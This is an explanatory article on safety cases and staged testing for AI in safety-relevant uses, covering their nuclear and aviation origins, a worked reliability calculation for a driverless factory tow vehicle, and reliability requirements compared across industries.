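# Staged testing and assurance cases for AI in safety-relevant uses

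## What assurance cases and staged testing are

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Staged testing is a way to gather this evidence. Developers first run the system where a failure would do little harm, and they move it to settings where a failure would do more harm only after the results meet conditions set in advance. Both practices developed around reactors, aircraft and medicines before modern artificial intelligence (AI) existed. Developers who put AI into cars, hospitals and factories now borrow from all three fields.

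Assurance has a fairly exact meaning in this field. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats it as justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), notes that a justified claim is not a guarantee.

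### Claim, argument and evidence

In an invented assurance case for an electric garage door, the claim is that, in ordinary household use, the closing door will not injure anyone standing beneath it. The argument is that a light beam crosses the opening, and the motor reverses when anything breaks the beam. If the beam fails, the motor still reverses when the door meets resistance, before the door pushes hard enough to hurt someone. The evidence is a record of 500 test closures on obstacles of different sizes and measurements of the force at the door's edge.

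Neither the argument nor the evidence is much use alone. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), which draws on years of reviewing safety cases, reports that a common failing is to include hundreds of pages of fault analysis but barely explain how the analysis bears on the safety objectives. A reader who saw only the 500 closures would have to guess whether a cardboard box is a fair stand-in for a child.

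Kelly's definition requires an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The word "acceptably" matters because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case needs an agreed level of tolerable risk to aim at. The argument must also be tied to a context because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place, and Kelly gives the example of a house brick. For an AI system, the context is its operating conditions, meaning the places, users, inputs and circumstances for which someone has approved it. In driving, engineers call these the operational design domain.

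A good case also addresses the reasons it might be wrong. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as the door moving down while someone is under it. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or unsupported by its evidence. A toddler lying on the floor below the light beam is a defeater for the first half of the garage-door argument, and the developer has to answer it with a lower beam or with force measurements that hold for a toddler. Dstl advises teams to look for these problems by trying to make the system misbehave, and suspects that a team with no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

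### How safety cases spread

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After a fire in a plutonium production reactor at Windscale in 1957, Parliament passed the first Nuclear Installations Act and the government set up an inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. An Act of that year requires operators to hold a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case.

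In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. Redesign and modification took nearly 18 months. The national electricity utility feared more such demands late in construction. This led to the pre-construction safety report, in which the operator makes a first version of the safety case before building starts.

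Other industries took up the idea after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical release at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how these accidents led to a European directive and then to British regulations of 1984, which required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the potential for a major accident and the measures against one. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases later, after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the method. Barrell (1992), who was then in charge of offshore safety at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, remarked in *Major hazards onshore and offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on the gaps in existing controls.

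Under a safety case regime, the operator must explain why its plant is safe, and a competent regulator challenges that explanation. Before the reform, rules tended to prescribe solutions. For example, a 1965 regulation quoted by Wilkinson forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A company could follow hundreds of such rules without having an overall account of why its plant was safe. Kelly sees this gap behind both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, where safety standards existed and people knew of the concerns, but designers and operators had not shown that they had thought the dangers through systematically.

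Preparing a safety case can itself reveal faults. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing a case for a 1970s platform, found excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. This anecdote from a regulator is weak evidence that safety cases reduce accidents overall, but it shows how they could.

One example of a bad safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel. The review that followed found that operators at the aircraft's base did not know its safety case existed, and that only one computer terminal gave full access to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, reprints the review's list of shortcomings in its guide *Safety cases* as a warning to inspectors. The guide replaces two earlier ones, and ONR's *Nuclear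 safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents it as a way to help operators turn their cases back into practical documents for running a site safely.

Feakins and colleagues report that safety cases are used today for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, AI companies and government institutes have also proposed them for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which developers build for many tasks rather than one specified function. Large language models are an example. The researchers criticize much of this newer work for concentrating on tests at release, whereas a traditional safety case starts with the first design decisions and stays in use until the system is retired.

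### Starting in the middle of the envelope

Flight testing is the clearest model of staged testing. An aircraft's performance envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which its designers intend it to fly. O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, writes in *The Right Stuff for AI* that test crews start in the "heart of the envelope", where they have most confidence in the design and the models. They taxi slowly, then fast. The first flight is often a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. They then work outward step by step, a process known as envelope expansion, until the aircraft has flown safely at its design limits. The results determine the limits for ordinary pilots.

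NASA's experimental X-59, a jet for quiet supersonic flight, went through this process in 2026. It had first flown in October 2025, at about 230 mph and 12,000 feet. Mechanics then removed the engine and more than 70 panels for inspection, so the plan for the second flight repeated a condition from the first before going on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet (NASA, 2026). By mid-April, the aircraft had reached 43,000 feet and about Mach 0.95 (NASA, 2026). On 12 June, days after its first supersonic flight, it flew at its design point of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, and NASA still planned months of further tests before flying it over towns to ask residents about the noise (NASA, 2026).

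Drug trials are staged in a similar way, but mainly by increasing the number of people exposed. US federal rules, in the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, describe a first phase with generally 20 to 80 people, which looks at side effects and at how the body handles the drug. A second phase tests effectiveness in usually no more than several hundred patients, and a third gathers fuller evidence of benefit and harm from several hundred to several thousand. Larger groups also help researchers find rarer side effects that a small trial would probably miss. *Step 3*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, says that about 70% of drugs in the first phase move on, compared with 33% of those in the second and 25–30% of those in the third. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter the first phase get through all three.

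In both fields, the work proceeds in stages, which are periods of testing or use under fixed limits. Between one stage and the next is a gate, the set of conditions for moving on. The stages run in order of consequence, meaning how much harm a system failure would cause in a given setting. Consequence depends on how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and whether anyone can undo it. Whether the harm can be undone matters most in surgery. For software that recognises anatomy during gallbladder removal, the pathway in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* calls for stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible surgical action.

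O'Connor thinks the flying analogy is useful but imperfect for AI. Speed and altitude are quantities, so "a little higher and faster" has a clear meaning. An AI system's envelope has many more dimensions, the same input can produce different outputs, and if the system keeps learning, its envelope may keep changing.

### Why machine learning strains the older methods

Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby put the typical target for critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, so engineers combine tests with near-complete knowledge of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or limits them.

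Machine learning removes much of that knowledge. A programmer who wants a machine to stop when an object comes within two metres writes a rule, and a reviewer can check the rule against the requirement. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for what a person looks like in a camera image. Engineers instead use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. They run it on labelled example images while a training procedure adjusts the values until the outputs match the labels well enough. The network's behaviour comes from the data, and a reviewer can learn very little about it by reading the values.

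The training examples therefore have to serve as the specification, and they can never be complete. This point is central to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of how to engineer such systems. A small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 307,200 possible versions, a number about 740,000 digits long. Nearly all of them are random static, but those showing a recognisable scene with a person in it are still far too many to test one by one. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples will produce a response between theirs. This is hard to ensure for some kinds of machine learning.

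The National Academies describe several ways in which this goes wrong. One image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Training also tends to lower the overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, so errors rise when those cases become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital. This mismatch between training data and later use is called distribution shift. Some settings are also open worlds, in which new kinds of vehicle or object will appear even within the approved operating conditions. Mathematical proof has helped little so far, because nobody can define precisely, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car, and the available proof methods do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore rely on testing, which covers only a sample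 of the cases a system could meet.

Bloomfield and Rushby place as little trust as possible in the learned component. They surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered parts that check or override it, so that the system's safety depends mainly on parts people can understand. The alternative is to improve and test the learned component until it is trustworthy. They accept that many systems need some of each, because the parts that check a self-driving car's learned component often have to recognise other road users too, and may need machine learning to do so.

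### How the case and the stages fit together

In an assurance case, the developer sets out what must be shown. Staged testing then supplies the evidence while limiting the harm from any surprise, so a team that has a case but skips the stages has no safe way to find out whether its claims are true. A team that tests carefully in stages without a case may collect many results without answering any particular question.

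Nuclear practice closely links assurance cases to staged testing. ONR expects an adequate safety case before a project moves to each new stage. At the early design stage, the case is mostly a statement of intentions and principles. By the time a plant operates, the case needs full arguments and evidence. Commissioning may have two cases, one for inactive commissioning and another for active commissioning, when radioactive material is present.

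A developer needs evidence about how an AI system performs in live use before allowing that use, but such evidence can come only from live use. Training data do not solve this problem. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that a medical algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still lack evidence from live clinical work. The solution is to make the early stages of testing safe for reasons that do not depend on the AI. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs but its outputs affect nothing. Later, the AI may act with a fallback, meaning a person, a simpler device or a safe state that takes over when the AI fails.

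Software companies often learn from use in a looser way. A minimum viable product (MVP) is the smallest version of a product that a team can release to learn from real users. In *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, Ries (2009) tells entrepreneurs to find it by cutting their first idea in half three times and shipping what is left. Failing fast means developing a product so that failures come early and often, while they are still easy to correct.

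### The factory vehicle

The following sections use one invented example. A factory uses 10 driverless tow vehicles to pull carts of parts around its site, where people also walk. Each vehicle meets a person in its path 20 times a day and works 250 days a year, so there are 10 × 20 × 250 = 50,000 encounters a year. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 encounters would occur about five times a year.

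A camera-based neural network detects people so that the vehicle can slow down or stop in time. A separate laser scanner measures the distance to anything ahead and stops the vehicle at close range. The scanner only has to detect that something is there, not recognise it as a person, and engineers can assess it by conventional methods. It is the network's fallback and the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But it may stop the vehicle too late if someone steps out from behind a rack within the stopping distance, so the factory still has to consider how often the network misses people.

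## Work out how reliable the AI must be

Suppose the supplier of the factory's camera network reports that the network finds the person in 99.9% of the test images that contain one. This figure measures accuracy, the share of right answers on a particular set of inputs. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job when needed, in the conditions where it is used. The camera takes many images during one encounter, so a miss in one image may do no harm if the network finds the person in the next. But consecutive images look much alike, so a network that misses a crouching worker once may keep missing them until it is too late to brake. Nobody can tell from the accuracy figure how many encounters will end that way.

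Safety is about avoiding harm, and it is a property of the whole system. A vehicle that can't move because its battery is flat is safe but unreliable. A vehicle with worn brakes is dangerous even if its neural network is excellent.

Engineers turn a safety goal into a reliability figure by working backwards from the harm. They identify the hazard, set a tolerable frequency for the harm, count the occasions on which it could happen, and account for everything else that would prevent it. The AI must provide whatever risk reduction is still needed. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends deriving the requirement from the system's specific purpose because that purpose, unlike general measures of a model's quality, shows which harms are possible.

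### Name the hazard

In the factory, the hazard is a vehicle that keeps moving towards a person after the point where it has to brake. This wording determines what counts as a failure. Defining the hazard as "the network does not recognise a person" would leave out cases where the network recognises the person half a second late.

Analysts find such gaps with lists of prompt words. The list in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), includes "none", "too late" and "too much". For the detector, "too much" suggests a detection when nobody is there, which might make the vehicle brake hard and throw its load onto someone walking beside it. That hazard needs its own calculation. The example below covers only missed and late detections, and counts both as misses. The IET also suggests inviting a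 data scientist to the analysis, since the other participants may not know how AI models fail.

### Set a tolerable frequency of harm

Many British engineers take their figures for tolerable risk from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The figures began with nuclear power, when Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B public inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regards a risk of around one in a million per year as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further reductions.

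The upper limits are loose, and HSE writes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, so a factory that only just met the limit for workers would be about 20 times as deadly as a building site.

Between the upper limit and one in a million, the employer must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Meeting a numerical target is therefore not enough. If a cheap barrier at a blind corner would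 prevent some encounters, the factory should install it even when the calculated risk already meets the target.

The present way of working also sets a standard. Where recognised good practice exists, HSE expects employers to follow it or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. If tow tractors with human drivers had seriously injured someone once every 400 site-years (one site operating for one year), a driverless system that did so once every 1,000 would be an improvement. But the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Driverless vehicles remove the risk to drivers but may increase the risk to people on foot, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells employers to count any risk they transfer to other people against the benefit.

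A limit on one person's risk covers every danger that person faces, so each hazard can take up only part of it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that the usual rule of thumb at major-hazard sites is to divide the limit by ten, assuming that a site has about ten comparable hazards. For one accident scenario at an existing site, they propose a target of one injury in 1,000 years or one death in 10,000 years.

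The factory adopts the injury figure, so it will tolerate one serious injury per 1,000 site-years from vehicles that fail to stop for people. Stanley and colleagues propose targets ten times tighter for a new project, even on an existing site. A stricter engineer could argue that driverless vehicles are a new project, in which case every limit calculated below should be ten times tighter.

The factory must then check how the risk is spread among its workers. If 50 people walk around the site and meet the vehicles equally often, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of serious injury a year. If one of them works beside the route and accounts for half of all encounters, that person's chance is 1 in 2,000. Stanley and colleagues give a similar case, an accident that kills six of the 30 operators and four of the eight maintenance technicians. Each technician faces a greater risk than each operator, because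 the accident kills half of the technicians and a fifth of the operators.

### Count the demands and credit the fallbacks

A demand is an occasion on which the detector has to work, and the factory has 50,000 of them a year. When the network misses someone, the laser scanner usually stops the vehicle, but it fails to do so in time once in 1,000 encounters. Of the encounters in which nothing stops the vehicle, 1 in 10 ends in a serious injury. In the others the person steps clear or the blow is light. If *m* is the probability that the network misses a person, then:

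serious injuries per year = 50,000 × *m* × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5*m*

The target is 1/1,000 a year, so *m* can be at most 1/5,000. At that limit the network misses 10 people a year. The scanner fails on one of them about once a century, and one in ten of those failures causes a serious injury, so there is one serious injury in 1,000 years.

Without the scanner, the expected number of injuries is 5,000*m*. The network must then miss no more than 1 person in 5 million, or one person a century across the whole site.

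The chemical industry calls this kind of arithmetic layer of protection analysis. Each independent safeguard is a layer, and analysts multiply the layers' failure probabilities. The multiplication is easy, and most of the mistakes are in the numbers that go into it. After a petrol tank overflowed and its vapour exploded at Buncefield in 2005, British regulators reviewed analyses from similar fuel depots. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that some depots claimed their operators would make a mistake only once in 1,000 times, a rate that specialists at the Health and Safety Executive regard as very low. One engineer did not know where the company's error figures came from, only that it had always used them. Other analyses took the chance of petrol vapour igniting from data on offshore blowouts, or used a radar maker's failure rate for one device as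 if it covered the whole tank gauge.

The factory could make all of these mistakes. To avoid them, its scanner figure must also cover the wiring and the controller, and include people the scanner detects too late. Its figure of 1 in 10 for serious injury must come from vehicles of similar weight and speed.

The camera and the scanner also act through the same brakes, and the limit of 1 in 5,000 assumes that the brakes always work. Brakes that failed in 1 encounter in 5 million would use up the whole target by themselves, so the factory has to reserve part of the target for them. If it reserved half for the brakes and other causes, the network's limit would tighten to 1 in 10,000.

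### When the camera and the scanner miss the same people

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the scanner works as well when the camera has missed someone as it does the rest of the time. This is doubtful, because both devices have difficulty detecting a worker who steps out from behind a rack or anyone in a cloud of dust. If the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 encounters in which the camera has missed the person, the expected number of injuries becomes 50*m*, and the network's limit tightens to 1 in 50,000.

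| Fallback | Scanner failures among people the camera misses | Most the network may miss | Misses per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, independent of the camera | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| Scanner that shares some of the camera's blind spots | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 |
| No scanner | – | 1 in 5 million | 0.01 |

Ordinary testing of the scanner could easily overlook the shared blind spots. In 5 million encounters, a scanner that fails once in 1,000 times will fail 5,000 times, and a network that misses 1 person in 5,000 will miss 1,000 people. If the failures were independent, the scanner would also fail on about one of those 1,000 people, but with the shared blind spots it fails on 10. Serious injuries are then ten times as frequent, even though the scanner's overall failure rate is the same. Testers therefore have to look at how the scanner performs on the people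 the camera missed, or set up the difficult situations deliberately.

Chambers and Pearson warn of more obvious cases at fuel depots. A high-level alarm gives no protection if the gauge that drives it has failed, and a stuck valve disables every alarm system that relies on closing it.

### Assuring the system around the AI

An independent scanner relaxes the network's limit by a factor of 1,000. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, build a general argument on this effect. They think too much research tries to make the AI itself safe, which restricts it to techniques or outputs that engineers can verify and so reduces its value. They would rather rely on a conventional safety function to protect people, like the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the AI then misbehaves, the safety function stops the machine more often than it should. This reduces output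 but should not hurt anyone, so they regard it as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. The developer has to show that the AI cannot interfere with the safety function, but the AI itself can be completely opaque and can even keep learning while in use.

Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to guard the AI from outside. They consider it intractable to align opaque models, that is, to make the models themselves behave as intended.

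The argument works for many machines, but the factory shows that the AI stops mattering for safety only if the safety device can handle every encounter alone. To do that, the scanner could fail at most once in 5 million encounters. A network that missed 1 person in 50 would leave 1,000 people a year to the scanner. The scanner would fail on about one of them, and the factory would have a serious injury every 10 years. The network would cause this without interfering with the scanner, just by increasing the number of demands on it, a risk that IET also points out. Winther and Fredriksen partly deal with this by adding a monitor, which hands control back to the machine's conventional controller when the AI is steering the machine towards danger.

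Often there is no such controller. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the nuclear regulator ONR, explains that if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, the developer would use it instead of the AI. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could keep to their lane by following a cable under the road, but this is simple only on roads that already have the cable.

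Developers can still limit what the AI does, for example by capping its outputs or confining a robot to an enclosed area. Adelard warns that tight limits are easier to check but give up some of the benefit of using AI. A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence score deserves little credit, because Adelard advises against treating such scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. Guarding is easier when conventional software can check an AI-generated design before anyone builds it, because the AI may then produce many bad designs without doing harm.

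When only another neural network can check the first one, shared failures are a serious concern. Two networks trained on similar images may both overlook a person in an unusual posture. The factory should assume the second network will catch only the share of the first one's misses that it caught in tests.

Reliability requirements are even harder to set for general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby note that for many of these models' tasks, it is difficult to specify a correct answer or check for one. Some harms do not involve a failure, as when a model competently helps someone make a biological weapon. The required reliability cannot be calculated until someone specifies a use, a hazard and a number of demands.

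A process can also move too fast for a fallback to work. When no independent safety function exists, Winther and Fredriksen accept that a monitor has to detect the problem and a conventional controller has to take over before the machine reaches an unsafe state. A tank that takes an hour to fill leaves time for this, but a moving vehicle may not.

This is especially a problem when the fallback is a person. Suppose a tow vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. If someone steps out 3 metres ahead, a supervisor watching on a screen has half a second to notice and press the stop button. The factory's calculation should therefore assume that the supervisor does not reduce this risk. Even with more time, operators' reliability varies from hour to hour with fatigue, experience and complacency, according to Chambers and Pearson. Adelard adds that operators may start to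 ignore a system that raises many false alarms. Supervisors are more useful for problems that develop slowly, where they have time to notice that one vehicle is failing to detect people more often than before and take it out of service.

A factory without a good fallback can still change the other numbers in the calculation. Barriers that cut the encounters from 50,000 to 5,000 a year would relax the network's limit tenfold, and a lower speed would shorten the stopping distance and make any collision less severe. With the barriers in place, the limit would be 1 in 500 if the factory had an independent scanner, but still 1 in 500,000 if it did not. If a factory without a scanner cannot show that its network is that reliable, it should keep people off the vehicles' routes altogether or continue to employ drivers.

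## How reliability requirements differ between industries

The tow-vehicle factory had to work out its own limit. In many industries, a regulator or standards committee has already done much of that work, so developers start from a published figure. The table compares nine kinds of use. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running.

| Use | What a failure can do, and to whom | Usual fallback | Required figure | Evidence the regulator accepts |
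|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Loss of the aircraft and everyone on board | Duplicate systems and the pilots | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Failure calculations for hardware, development practice for software |
| Rail | Collision or derailment, harming passengers and people on the track | Stopping the train | In the EU, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if many could die, 10⁻⁷ if few could | Safety case that an independent assessor has checked |
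| Nuclear protection systems | Release of radioactive material, harming workers and neighbours | A second protection system of a different design | Down to about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for one computer-based system | In the UK, good production plus independent checks |
| Process plants | Fire, explosion or toxic release, harming workers and neighbours | Relief valves, alarms and other layers | Usually between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 10,000 | Hardware calculations, regular tests and a controlled development process |
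| Road vehicles | Collision, harming occupants and other road users | The driver or, in a driverless car, a controlled stop | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most critical hardware; for driverless cars, comparison with a human driver | Audits, a safety case and tests |
| Medical devices and clinical software | Wrong or late treatment, harming one patient at a time | A clinician | No general figure | Risk analysis and clinical evidence |
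| Ships | Collision, grounding or fire, harming crew, passengers and coasts | The crew | No general figure for software | Compliance with detailed rules, or proof of equivalence |
| Factory robots | Crushing or impact, harming workers nearby | An emergency stop | Often 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | Certified safety devices and a risk assessment |
| Advisory uses | A missed warning | The inspections and protection already in place | Often none | Proof that someone still checks the output |

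### Aircraft and trains

The aviation figure comes from some simple arithmetic in the guidance to American and European certification rules. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and shared the allowance equally among them:

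10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The number 100 was assumed for convenience. Less severe failures have looser limits, at 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" failure that could kill a few people and 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" one that mainly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

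The required reliability therefore depends heavily on which category the manufacturer chooses. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classed its unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 two crews could not do so, and 346 people died. In the terms of the factory calculation, Boeing had overestimated the reliability of the human fallback.

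Trains have an advantage over aircraft because they can stop, so signalling engineers design equipment in which a broken wire or dead relay turns the signal red. The two targets in European Union law apply to failures that could lead directly to an accident, and only when a railway chooses to estimate the risk numerically. The railway may instead follow a recognised code of practice or show that the new system closely resembles one already accepted as safe. Someone proposing a neural network will struggle to find either an established code or a similar system with a long record.

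### Nuclear and process plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature goes out of range, which may happen only about once a year. Engineers therefore state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one occasion when the plant needs it. In British practice, the lowest probability that can be claimed for one computer-based system has long been about 1 in 10,000. A designer who needs a lower probability adds a second protection system that uses different technology.

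Chemical plants and refineries use the same measure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, and IEC 61511, its version for the process industries, sort safety functions into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each band is defined one way for functions needed at most once a year and another way for functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: failures on demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
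|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The two columns match for a function that the plant needs once a year. If that function fails once in 100 demands, it lets an accident begin about once in 100 years, or roughly once in a million hours, since a year has 8,760 hours. The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is one failure in 100 demands in one column and one failure in a million hours in the other.

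For simple equipment the failure probability comes largely from hidden faults. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the chance of finding the valve stuck when it is needed is approximately:

failures per year × test interval in years ÷ 2

With a yearly test, the formula gives 1/50 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 100. With a monthly test, it gives 1 in 1,200. The formula works because a test that finds a stuck valve leads to a repair. It doesn't account for programming mistakes or a neural network's blind spots, which are present from the first day and go undetected by any test that doesn't trigger them.

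IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes by prescribing development methods that become stricter at higher levels. Its 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, though engineers often quote it as if it covered every use. The larger obstacle, which the IET describes, is that developers build AI with methods very different from those conventional safety standards recommend, so they need another argument to show that the result is equally safe.

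### Road vehicles

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. At the strictest grade, random hardware faults must defeat the safety function less than once in 100 million hours. This limit covers faults such as a failed memory chip, but not a neural network overlooking a cyclist in camera images while the hardware works correctly. A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses such errors but leaves the manufacturer to propose and defend the criteria for accepting the risk.

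New United Nations rules require driverless cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The detailed requirements are qualitative, such as the requirement that the driving system "shall not cause a collision". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft rules and says they contain no objective, quantitative performance requirement.

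A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are chosen. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, sets out three standards that law reformers considered: a driverless car could be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The government favours the first, which it considers a higher standard than the average because average drivers include drunk and distracted people. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

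Manufacturers told the government that nobody had defined or could measure a standard stricter than "careful and competent". But "careful and competent" is also hard to measure until someone picks a test. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has chosen as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft lists behaviours such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users, on the assumption that a fleet which shows them will also have fewer collisions. That assumption needs evidence, because a car could behave well throughout its test and still fail in a rare situation that the test did not include. British law provides a later check by requiring the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year.

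Draft UN guidance gives manufacturers more freedom. According to a summary in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, judge its behaviour or combine several methods, and regulators should not presume that any method is best. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with benchmarks of very different difficulty. Reviewers of the safety case need to examine the benchmark before looking at the results.

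### Hospitals, ships and factories

A failure in clinical software usually harms one patient at a time, although the same mistake can recur at every hospital that installs it. ISO 14971, the medical industry's standard for risk management, leaves each manufacturer to decide what risk is acceptable and to justify the decision. Under IEC 62304, the companion standard for software, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, because there is no agreed method for estimating the probability. They then classify the software by the harm a failure would cause, after allowing for safeguards outside the software.

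Medical regulators judge a program's error rates against the alternative. Suppose a program reads 10,000 screening scans, of which 80 show a cancer. If it finds 90% of the cancers and correctly clears 95% of the healthy patients, it misses 8 cancers and raises 496 false alarms. This error rate would be unacceptable in a signalling system, but it may be an improvement in a clinic if doctors working alone would miss 12 cancers. The program's value also depends on how doctors use its results, because a doctor who rechecks every scan may catch some of the 8 missed cancers, while one who trusts the program will not. In England, National Health Service standards require two clinical safety cases, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that deploys the software.

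A ship's crew often has minutes to react, though a large ship may need more than a mile to stop. When the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, considers new rules, it uses risk limits of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers and people ashore. These match HSE's upper limits for workers and the public. The limits guide the people who write the rules, and a shipbuilder does not have to show that an autopilot meets them. Instead, the builder follows the detailed rules of a classification society, a private body that inspects ships, or shows that an unusual design is equally safe. In 2025, the IMO scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for 2026 and a mandatory one to be in force from 2032.

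Standards for factory machinery use performance levels from *a* to *e*. Level *d*, which the standard for driverless industrial trucks requires for detecting people, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. This is the same range as SIL 2 for functions in frequent use. The tow vehicles show how easily someone can misread such a figure. If each vehicle runs for 10 hours a day, it meets a person twice an hour. With an independent scanner, the camera network may miss 1 person in 5,000. An engineer who looked this up in the left-hand column of the SIL table would announce that the network needs SIL 3. That column is for functions needed at most once a year. In the correct column, the network's misses come to:

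2 encounters per hour × 1/5,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

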